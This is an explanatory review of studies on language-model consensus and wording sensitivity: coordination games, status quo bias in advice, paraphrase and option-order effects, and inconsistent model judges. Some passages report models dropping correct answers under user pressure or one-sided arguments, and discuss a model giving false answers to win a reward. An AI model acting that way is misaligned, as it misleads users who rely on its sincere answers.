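The question therefore has a right answer for someone who cares only about surviving, but for someone who cares about everyone, the answer depends on how they expect the others to vote. Neither wording specifies what the voter cares about or how the others are likely to vote, so a model has to assume both.

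### What each wording leaves out

The wordings may have influenced the models' answers, because each makes the advantage of only one option explicit. The individual wording states that choosing A guarantees survival, but readers have to work out that everyone lives if B wins. The group wording states that everyone lives if B wins, but omits that those who choose A live either way. The disease problem has a similar gap when it gives only the number saved or only the number who die.

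A wording could include both advantages, one of them or neither:

| | States that everyone lives if B wins | Leaves this to be worked out |
|---|---|---|
| States that those who choose A live | About half chose B (Opper) | 4% chose B (Wang and Zhang) |
| Leaves this to be worked out | 69% chose B (Wang and Zhang) | Not tested |

The figure in the top left comes from two informal polls by the AI company Opper, which used the red and blue buttons and stated both advantages. Blue received 25 of 49 votes in one poll and, by Opper's count, 20 of 39 in the other, which was worded almost identically. The models and labels differed from Wang and Zhang's, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. They suggest that a panel of models told both advantages has no real consensus, and that each of Wang and Zhang's wordings produced a consensus by omitting information.

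The two wordings also differ at exactly 50%. Under the individual wording, B is fatal only if it gets less than half the votes, so a tie kills nobody. Under the group wording, neither option has more than half in a tie, so the outcome is undefined. Wang and Zhang's table of cases wrongly treats a tie as a win for B under both. With billions of voters, an exact tie is too unlikely to explain a swing of 64 percentage points, but the error shows that a claim of equivalence can easily fail in one case.

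Answers with visible reasoning changed much less between wordings. B made up 0.3% of these answers under the individual wording and 25.4% under the group wording, so A remained more common. For answers without visible reasoning, the figures were 5.4% and 81.1%. A model that works through the cases can find that A is safe even when the text doesn't say so. Wang and Zhang present this comparison as exploratory, and the models that showed their reasoning may have differed from the others in other ways.

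Wang and Zhang also suggest that models are more sensitive to wording when they cannot communicate. Their experiment cannot support this, because none of the models could communicate under either wording.

### Changing the reason to agree

In the survival vote, the wish to vote with the majority is mixed with self-preservation and concern for others. Another kind of probe separates these motives by asking a question whose answers are all equally good and changing only the reward for agreeing.

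Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a letter, a positive number and eight other things. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others would receive a reward only if their answer matched another participant's, and a third group only if it differed. People could win a $1 bonus, while the models were only told that there was a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of instructions.

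To measure agreement, Ballestero and colleagues calculated how often two randomly chosen answers are the same. Economists call this the *coordination index*. For *n* answers, of which *m*₁ are the first option, *m*₂ the second and so on,

index = [*m*₁(*m*₁ − 1) + *m*₂(*m*₂ − 1) + …] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose ten models name a number, and six choose 7, three choose 42 and one chooses 1. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.4, so two models drawn at random agree 40% of the time. The results, averaged over the twelve questions, were as follows.

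| How often two answers agree | Any valid answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column confirms that models can agree often even when no answer is better than another. Two different models named the same thing 36% of the time without being asked to match. The other columns show that this agreement responds to incentives. Compared with the first column, different models agreed more often when matching was rewarded and less than a quarter as often when differing was rewarded.

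### Options that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who can't communicate often make the same choice because one option, called a *focal point*, stands out to all of them. For example, if two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, they usually both choose heads. The common leaning towards heads serves no purpose when someone is only imagining a coin toss, but it becomes a good reason to say "heads" when there is a reward for matching.

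An option may stand out because most people would pick it anyway, or because a rule that everyone can find singles it out, even if few people would otherwise pick it. Models seem to use both. The table gives their most common answer to each of six questions from Ballestero and colleagues.

| Question | Any valid answer | Matching pays |
|---|---|---|
| Positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) |
| Letter | a (27%) | e (50%) |
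| City | Tokyo (45%) | Paris (53%) |
| Shape | Triangle (38%) | Circle (63%) |
| Month | January (23%) | January (51%) |
| Colour | Blue (78%) | Blue (82%) |

Rewording changed the leading answer on six of the twelve questions. When any number would do, only about 6% of the models' answers were "1", but 1 is the first positive number, which makes it easy for models choosing separately to agree on. Similarly, "e" was only the fifth most common letter they chose, but it is the most common letter in English text.

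The leading answer stayed the same on the other six questions, although they were just as arbitrary. January and blue already stood out, so a reward for matching only strengthened the consensus. A tester should therefore record both the leading answer and the index, because either can change without the other.

The instructions that offered a reward for matching or differing also included advice to think thoroughly, which the plain request for any valid answer did not. Ballestero and colleagues later added this advice to the plain request for 14 of the models. Agreement between copies of the same model fell from 57% to 45%, and agreement between different models fell from 35% to 26%. Since the advice alone reduced agreement, the reward for matching probably had a larger effect than the first table suggests, and the reward for differing a smaller one.

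Not every model's agreement rate changed much with the incentive. Two copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 92% of the time when any answer would do, 92% when matching was rewarded and 93% when differing was rewarded. To a tester who had only this model, its arbitrary choices would look as stable as answers to factual questions. Copies of other models agreed less when differing was rewarded, but they still matched far more often than two people did.

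Differing is difficult partly because it requires randomness. Two identical programs that always give the same output will match every time, even when they are rewarded for differing. If each chose a letter at random, they would match only once in 26 tries on average. The models did have enough answers to choose from. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. So if models still agree when rewarded for differing, they may be failing to vary their answers rather than sticking to the one they think is right.

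### Matching from a fixed list

Ballestero and colleagues left their questions open-ended because models tend to favour options that appear early in a list. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used lists and shuffled the order. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and gave them to more than 20 models under three instructions:

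1. Pick: choose any option.
2. Guess: predict which option a partner will choose.
3. Coordinate: choose the same option as a partner, who is trying to do the same.

Every option on a list was worth the same number of points. Aharon and colleagues multiplied the coordination index by the number of options, so a score of about 1 means agreement was no higher than chance. With five options, complete agreement gives a score of 5. The table gives average scores for people and for two families of large open models.

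| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People picked almost at random when they had no reason to match, and agreed much more when they did. The models' scores started higher and rose by less than a third as much. In one Nottingham question, about winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, the models did not improve at all. Converted back into the chance that two answers agree, the scores were:

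| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 72% | 87% |
| Models | 56% | 38% | 54% |

People who were trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. The models agreed with each other slightly more when they were not asked to coordinate.

Models may fail to coordinate because different options stand out to them. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to match a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, the start of a new millennium. Models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, while models tended to choose whichever place was listed first, which produces no stable consensus once a tester shuffles the list. More reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then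 chose the first option anyway.

Telling models what to look for made a large difference. When Aharon and colleagues told models to choose the option most unlike the others, nearly all of them chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. On a question about times of the week, models split between two answers until told to choose as a person from Nottingham would. They then nearly always chose Saturday night, as people did.

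Merely identifying the partner had much less effect in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. Agreement changed by two percentage points or less whether the prompt described the partner as an identical copy or as another person. The models' written reasoning took the partner's identity into account, but their answers stayed much the same.

### Would a fact hold still?

A reward can decide an arbitrary pick, but it leaves the reasons for believing a fact untouched, so a sincere factual answer should stay the same. A tester sees only what a model says, however. A model that understands a reward for differing could name Sydney as Australia's capital while knowing perfectly well that it is Canberra. The predictions therefore depend on whether the model answers sincerely or pursues the reward:

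| | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pick | Moves to a focal point, or stays if it is already there | Spreads out |
| Fact, sincere answer | Stays | Stays |
| Fact, answer chosen for the reward | Becomes whatever the model expects others to say | Becomes something the model expects others not to say |

Rewarding models for matching each other usually distorts factual answers less, because the truth is a good focal point. If a model predicts that the others will correctly name Australia's capital, "Canberra" is the best choice whether it is answering sincerely or to earn the reward. But if it predicts that most of the panel will make the popular mistake of answering "Sydney", it is more likely to earn the reward by giving that answer too. Its change of answer would reflect a prediction about the panel and would not make the question any less factual.

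Ballestero and colleagues' instructions show how to limit what a reward can change. A model could replace Paris with another place, but the answer still had to be a city. Similarly, a tester could ask models for a true statement about Australia and reward them for giving different ones. The reward would then affect which true statement they choose without encouraging false ones.

Neither experiment offered these rewards on questions with a single correct answer, so neither tested the prediction that answers to factual questions will stay the same. A tester can check it by including questions about well-known facts alongside arbitrary choices. If a reward for differing changes a model's answers about capital cities, the model is following the reward, and its answers to disputed questions will be hard to interpret. It also helps to ask in separate conversations what the model believes and what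 it would say to win the reward.

### Plans that already exist

When people choose between keeping things as they are and changing them, the current arrangement can act as a default. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots said yes to a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place, but only 34% when it was new. The underlying paper is *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, published in Environmental Research Communications.

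ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that advised a political staffer against making wind turbines pause while birds migrate. The pause would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. When the staffer asked about repealing an existing pause, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, covering animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They ran each scenario at every trade-off size from 1% to 100%, once describing the plan as new and once as existing, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. Another AI model sorted the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample.

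The effect is large, with models advising staying the course about twice as often (70% versus 34%). DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that they were 7.5 times more likely to do so. That figure is a ratio of odds, so reading it as a ratio of probabilities overstates the effect. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of any other answer. The overall averages give odds of 0.70/0.30 ≈ 2.3 and 0.34/0.66 ≈ 0.5, a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is probably higher because it compares answers to the same scenario instead of overall averages.

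The choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, as ScholarPeer notes, and two newer models showed the same pattern. Consulting another company's chatbot would therefore do little to correct the leaning. If all six chatbots advised keeping the pause for birds, they might agree more because it was already in force than because of its merits. But advice about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the leaning.

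Still, introducing a new policy and keeping an existing one are different choices. Repealing a policy can waste money already spent and disrupt people who have adapted to it. A government's decision to adopt it may also be some evidence in its favour. A careful adviser could recommend keeping a policy they would not have introduced, so the change in advice does not by itself show a contradiction.

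The size of the trade-off can help a tester judge how much weight a model gives to the existing arrangement. Suppose a chatbot would introduce the pause only if it meant losing no more than 5% of the emissions savings, but would keep an existing pause even if it meant losing up to 40%. The difference of 35 percentage points is the extra loss the chatbot would accept because the pause is already in place. The tester could then ask whether the drawbacks of repeal justify a gap that large.

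In the turbine example, the staffer asks whether to introduce the pause in one version and whether to repeal it in the other. A chatbot that favours existing policies would say no to both, but so would one that tends to reject whatever the user proposes. Asking "should we keep the pause?" as well as "should we repeal it?" would distinguish between the two. A third version, in which a new government has to choose between pausing and not pausing, would show which option the chatbot favours when there is no existing policy.

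## Factual questions whose answers also change with wording

Models often change their answers to factual questions when the wording changes, so a reversed consensus does not by itself show that a question has no single right answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from four sets with answer keys. They chose settings that remove random variation, so that any differences came from the wording. They graded answers to the factual questions as correct, wrong or not attempted. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

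| Questions | Correct, original wording | Correct, most common grade across wordings | Most common grade differs from original | More than one grade across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38% | 38% | 14% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76% | 75% | 9% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% | 94% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94% | 91% | 5% | 8% |

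The overall scores barely change because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Taking the most common grade across wordings did not make GPT-4.1 more accurate, so the answer that most wordings produce is no more likely to be right than the answer to the original question.

Some of these changes are between an answer and no answer, rather than between two rival answers. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model, got about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right but received more than one grade on 47% of them, so it must mostly have alternated between a wrong answer and none.

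Imperfect paraphrases could explain a few more changes. Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of the pairs they checked asked exactly the same thing. If 5% of paraphrases change the question, 23% of sets of five will contain at least one that does. However, a stricter check did not change Faghih and colleagues' conclusions.

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent across wordings, but none was fully consistent. The paraphrase generator in *Hallucination-R1* searches for equivalent wordings that produce wrong answers, and it found some even for larger and stronger models. A tester who searches hard enough for wordings that make models disagree will therefore find them even for some questions on which the models had agreed on the correct answer.

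Faghih and colleagues graded each model separately. In a panel, much of this variation would cancel out if different models changed their answers on different questions. The consensus reverses only when enough models shift the same way on the same question.

### Questions that name an answer

Naming an answer in the question can shift different models' answers in the same direction. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in law, medicine and finance in *Framing QA*. In one case, someone wants to take a national chain to a small-claims court and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts classed this as a question about courts. A model might be asked "Is this a courts question?" (correct answer: yes), "Is this a consumer question?" (no) or "This is not a courts question, correct?" (no). Other versions add a reason that points towards the right category or a wrong one.

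Each case produced about 63 yes-or-no questions and, except for one legal task, about 33 multiple-choice ones. Nine open models answered them without reasoning first. The table covers four of these models.

| Model | Yes/no: average accuracy | Yes/no: cases with every answer right | Multiple choice: average accuracy | Multiple choice: cases with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 0% | 48% | 1% |
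| Mistral 7B | 57% | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0% | 59% | 31% |

None of the nine models answered every yes-or-no question correctly for even one case. This standard is very strict. A model that was right 99% of the time, with random errors, would meet it in only about half of the cases. The average yes-or-no scores are also close to 50%, which a model could get by always answering "yes", because every question has a negated version with the opposite answer. Mistral 7B seems to have tended to answer "yes". It was right on every question whose answer was "yes" in 31% of cases, but there was no case where it was right on every question whose answer was "no".

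Some of the wordings also ask a different question. One version asks whether the small-claims case is a courts question "based on the user's dissatisfaction" with a shop that has closed. The answer key lists "no", presumably because dissatisfaction is not a reason to put the case in that category. A model that answers "yes" has the category right and may only have ignored the reason. The categories are also partly a matter of definition, since a customer who sues a shop arguably has a consumer question as well as a courts question.

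The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret because those questions were not negated. With a neutral question, the models were right 55–62% of the time. Naming the correct option raised this to 70–90%, and naming a wrong one lowered it for seven of the nine models. Most of the models moved towards the named answer, so a panel's majority answer could reverse, though Kim and colleagues did not count panel votes. Naming an answer can also give the models information, since someone who asks "Is this a consumer question?" may have a reason to think it is.

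The errors clustered in particular cases. If Phi-4's multiple-choice errors had been independent, it would have got every answer right in about one case in five million. It did so in 37% of cases (on a slightly different set of questions from the table's). Rewording the question could apparently change the model's answers in some cases but not in others.

### Shuffled options

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The content of the most frequent answer, regardless of its letter, was the same in all three orders for 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and 35% with GPT-4.1-mini. A model that guessed at random under each order would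 keep the same answer about 6% of the time.

Lack of knowledge and question format both seem to have affected the answers. Each model answered only about half of the questions correctly in the original order, so many of its answers were probably uncertain. Both models also chose the letter D about 15% of the time instead of 25%, whatever option it stood for. The "majority" in this experiment is a vote among one model's own answers, so the result shows that individual models gave inconsistent answers, not that the majority across a panel of models changed.

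Both models date from 2025. Stronger reasoning models are much more consistent on questions they can answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 went from right to wrong or wrong to right on 0.5% of them. The other large reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so on at most 6.2%, while two small ones did so on 25% and 30%.

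Much of the small models' inconsistency had causes other than order. When Ku asked the same question five times without shuffling, they gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of the questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5. The large models were also correct at least 93% of the time, so the test contained few questions on which their answers were likely to vary. The test is therefore weak evidence of how shuffling would affect their answers to questions as hard for them as GPQA was for GPT-4.1.

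A more recent check of option order, in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), produced mixed results. Models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini answered each item 33 times, 21 with the options in one order and 12 with the order flipped. All 33 answers were the same in 83% of model-item combinations. GPT-5-mini was an exception in later questions about its answers. It leaned towards the first option by 16 percentage points when restating its view openly, but towards the last by 23 points when answering yes or no.

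Small open models still change some of their answers when only the format of a question changes. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options and separated the three candidates that a model seriously considered from the options it had nearly ruled out. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the nearly ruled-out options still changed 15.3% and 6.0%. A preference for certain letters or positions cannot explain the changes from the second shuffle, because the candidates kept their letters and positions.

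*Prism-1* (2026) used the same two models and moved the letters and the options separately, much as Huang's crossed design did for yes-or-no questions. Changing only the letters changed 14.0% of Qwen's answers, and moving the options while keeping each one's letter changed 22.7%. Sorting the options into a fixed order before asking would stop shuffling from changing a model's answers. The answers would then pass a shuffling test, even though they would still depend partly on where the sorting put each option.

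### The same wrong answer

Models can also agree on a wrong answer and keep giving it when the question is reworded. The main part of Ding's audit used answers collected by 53 students, who each wrote their own prompts. For 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, every student who tested the question got a wrong answer that the model repeated at least 80% of the time. These errors survived some rewording, though on average only two or three students tested each question.

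Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions to see whether models from two companies make the same mistakes. The last column adjusts for each model's preference for certain letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
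| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. The third column estimates *c*, the chance that two wrong answers coincide. All its values are far above 0.33, the value expected if the three wrong options were equally tempting. Ding shuffled the options only for the two GPT models, so it is unclear whether the shared errors would persist if the options were reordered.

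All four models got the same six of the 46 questions wrong. On one of these, the official answer was B and every model chose D. That agreement is more striking because GPT-4.1 tends to avoid D. Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case some of the shared errors are correct answers.

Flawed questions may be common in tests that use automatically written paraphrases. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026), one model wrote paraphrases and false answers for a set of factual questions, and another checked them. Two of the researchers then reviewed 690 of the items and accepted 457. They rejected an item if its official answer was wrong or out of date, if the question was ambiguous, if a paraphrase changed the answer, or if a supposedly false answer was unsuitable. When a model's answer changes on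 such an item, the change may be due more to the item's flaws than to the model.

### Does the text have the property, or lack it?

Model judges often answer factual questions too, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether a text had a property and, separately, whether it lacked that property. The four properties were truthfulness, toxicity, correct grammar and giving usable help with a prohibited goal. Most texts either have a given property or lack it, so a judge that answers "yes" to one question should answer "no" to the other.

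Every judge contradicted itself on some texts. The average contradiction rate across the four tasks was 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, 5.8% for GPT-5 and 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, but 66% for Llama 3.2 1B. These figures include any variation that would have occurred without rewording, so the effect of rewording on the best judges may be smaller.

A very high rate of self-contradiction suggests misreading or a fixed habit. Random guessing would produce contradictions half the time, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity pairs, usually giving the same answer to both questions. On grammar it contradicted itself only 4% of the time. It could evidently handle a reversed question, so something about the words "toxic" and "non-toxic" probably caused the contradictions.

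Llama judges leaned slightly towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed, and OpenAI's judges towards rejecting it. These leanings would partly cancel out on a mixed panel but add up on a panel from one company, although for the larger models they were only one or two percentage points. Hwang and colleagues did not combine the judges' votes, so their results show that individual judges contradicted themselves, but not whether a panel's verdict would change.

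Judges can also change their verdicts when the instruction keeps the same direction. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items. Each judge saw each item twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They then calculated

effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement with itself on the same wording

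A negative result means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, and the loss was about three times as large for ratings of coherence from 1 to 5 as for any other task. The subtraction can make an erratic judge look stable, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has less agreement to lose. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

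They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one instruction mistakenly reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less consistent than it was. In that version, the better of two candidates also always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" would have scored perfectly.

### Rewording is not argument

Dutta and colleagues' experiment can be used to compare rewording a question with arguing against the answer. They started from facts that a small model could state under two different wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model, confidently asserted a false answer, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. Across eight models, the model adopted the false answer at some point for between 52% and 96% of the facts.

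For 115 of these cases, the researchers later put the question again without any pressure. With the original wording, the models answered 108 correctly, and with a new wording they answered 101 correctly. Seven of the 115 were therefore wrong even without rewording, and the new wording added only seven more on balance. The same models had abandoned all 115 answers under pressure. (The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers selected cases in which pressure had worked.)

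The false answer did not always persist once the argument was removed. Of 46 cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 correctly with the whole argument still in the conversation, and 42 correctly when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement came before. The other models tested showed no clear difference.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how models respond to an argument alone, without an insistent user. A model first wrote an argument for a wrong option. In a new conversation, the model answered the question and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. The questions came from the knowledge test MMLU, and the models answered without reasoning. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

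| Model | Argument with no named source | Model told that it wrote the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

If all seven models had started with the right answer, three or four would have abandoned it on average, so the right answer would have lost its majority on many questions. But this would not count as a reversal in a rewording test, because a counter-argument, unlike a paraphrase, adds a claim that may be a reason to change one's mind. A model that switches from Canberra to Sydney after reading an argument for Sydney is too easily persuaded, but its switch is not evidence about whether Australia's capital is a matter of convention.

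Even here, the hint that another answer was right may have mattered more than the content of the argument. One-sentence arguments succeeded 48% of the time and ten-sentence arguments 50%. The words "this reasoning supports another choice as correct" introduced each one. A tester should keep such hints out of a paraphrase, since "Isn't it Sydney?" puts some pressure on the model as well as rewording the question.

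### Signs that there is a right answer

Factual questions, unlike arbitrary picks, have a correct answer, and more reasoning tends to move models' answers towards it. When Ding's students asked GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step, its most frequent answer changed from wrong to right two to five times as often as from right to wrong. In Ku's experiment, turning on GPT-5's thinking corrected 38 answers and made three correct answers wrong.

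*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests why this happens by distinguishing facts that a model has stored from facts it can recall immediately. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not immediately available. The benefit was greatest where direct recall was weakest. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. If two wordings differ mainly in how easily a model can recall a stored fact from them, thinking should make its answers to the two agree more often.

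Without an answer key, a tester can see whether the answers to different wordings converge, but not whether they are correct. Convergence alone is weaker evidence, because reasoning can also lead models to adopt the same unstated rule, as it seems to have done with gambles.

Extra attempts also don't make up for missing knowledge. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question several times before answering it. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, but its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, mainly because it declined to answer less often.

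Evidence should also settle a factual question if the model follows it, but Dutta and colleagues found that models can fail badly to do so. When a user offered a true correction without support, the models answered correctly in 108 of 115 cases. When the user made a false claim and attached a verified passage that contradicted it, they answered correctly in only 24. The models seem to have followed the claim and ignored the passage. A tester who adds evidence should therefore supply the source without saying which answer it supports.

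The most useful check depends on what may have caused the change:

| Possible cause | Check | If there is a right answer | If the choice is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Allow reasoning, or supply a neutral source | Wordings should lead to the same answer | A source has nothing to settle |
| Format | Balance the order and labels, then ask for a free answer | The same content should lead in each format | Answers may spread out or move to another option that stands out |
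| Misreading | Ask the model to restate the question before answering | Answers should agree when the restatements do | Answers may differ even when the restatements agree |
| Flawed item | Have an expert check the wording and the official answer | One answer should remain after correction | Several answers will still be acceptable |

These checks work best when at least some of the models could find the answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that a model had not stored. If no model knows a fact and the tester has no source to give them, the models can only guess, and their guesses will be swayed by the order of the options or a familiar name, just as arbitrary picks are.

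## Conventional agreement that survives rewording

Agreement can survive rewording even when a question has no right answer. For example, there is no correct metaphor for time, yet language models keep choosing the same one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

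Jiang and colleagues then tested whether such habits depend on the wording. They took 30 open-ended prompts, had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each, and had a model check that the meaning stayed the same. Each of 42 models answered every version 20 times. To compare two answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity was 0.821 for answers to the same prompt and 0.781 when one answer came from the original prompt and the other from a paraphrase.

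A drop of 0.04 is small on a scale where randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. But those random pairs mostly answer different prompts, and any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a joke about electric cars. A model that switched from calling time a river to calling it a weaver might still get a fairly high score. Metaphors written by people would be a better baseline.

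The averages also seem to compare each model only with itself, so they show that individual models are consistent, not that a panel's consensus survives. Jiang and colleagues also compared different models and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between their answers, but they didn't reword the prompts for that comparison. Some of their examples suggest that a consensus can survive rewording. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B both compared time to a river under all five wordings. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate repetition, so the examples don't show how often a consensus survives. A tester could measure that by recording the main image in each answer and counting how many models use a river under each wording.

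### Which sentences matter?

People who read the same article often disagree about which sentences are worth remembering, and none of them has to be wrong. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models with people who had highlighted web pages for their own purposes, using 2,523 sets of highlights from 120 pages. Each model ranked every sentence on each page by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth, or 14 sentences on a typical page of 70.

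Some overlap is to be expected, because readers and models may both favour sentences near the top of a page or of a certain length. Nakayashiki and Watanabe estimated this overlap by repeatedly replacing each chosen sentence with another of similar position and length.

| | Shared picks out of 14 | Expected from position and length | Extra agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
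| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

These two models agree unusually closely. For the median pair among the 18 models, the extra agreement was about 1.3 sentences, roughly twice that of two readers. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did. Older summarising programs, which don't use language models, showed almost no extra agreement, so two methods don't agree this much just because both are automatic.

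The comparison favours the models in two ways. The models all had the same instruction, whereas the readers had none. The researchers also took each model's top 14 sentences but a random 14 from readers who had highlighted more than 14. Treating GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 like the readers cut the gap from about 2.3 extra sentences to 1.1.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe reworded the instruction only to check single models against themselves. With a paraphrased instruction, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the extra agreement it had with itself when it answered the original instruction again. Its choices hardly depended on the wording, although no reader's highlights show that they were right. The study did not compare different models after rewording the instruction, so the 8.7 shared picks are evidence of a shared habit under one wording.

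### Diagnosing with too little evidence

Some questions have a right answer once someone fixes the definitions, but still leave room for judgment. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, gave models 100 excerpts from online tutoring sessions and asked why pupils had got mathematics questions wrong. The options were five possible causes, including a gap in understanding and a slip in carrying out the right method, and a sixth for excerpts that did not contain enough information. Two researchers labelled the excerpts independently, disagreed on 29, and settled those by discussion to produce a reference set.

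Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of items and would agree on 30% by chance, *κ* is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The results for the three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were as follows.

| Comparison | *κ* |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.755 to 0.781 |
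| One model and the human reference | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| The models' majority vote and the human reference | 0.568 |
| The two researchers before discussion | 0.588 |

Each model matched the reference about as well as the researchers had initially matched each other, so the task is hard for people too. The models agreed more closely with one another, partly because they all left fewer cases undiagnosed, choosing "not enough information" for 9–10% of the excerpts, compared with 21% in the reference set. In one excerpt, the pupil's answer broke off halfway through a calculation. The researchers gave no diagnosis, but all three models reported a gap in understanding.

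How much evidence a diagnosis needs is partly a matter of choice, and the three models seem to use a similarly low threshold. Cohn and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, so they did not test whether rewording it would change this threshold. Listing the causes in a different order would probably not reveal the low threshold. It would be better to ask first whether the excerpt contains enough evidence, and only then ask for a cause.

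### Moral ratings that hold steady

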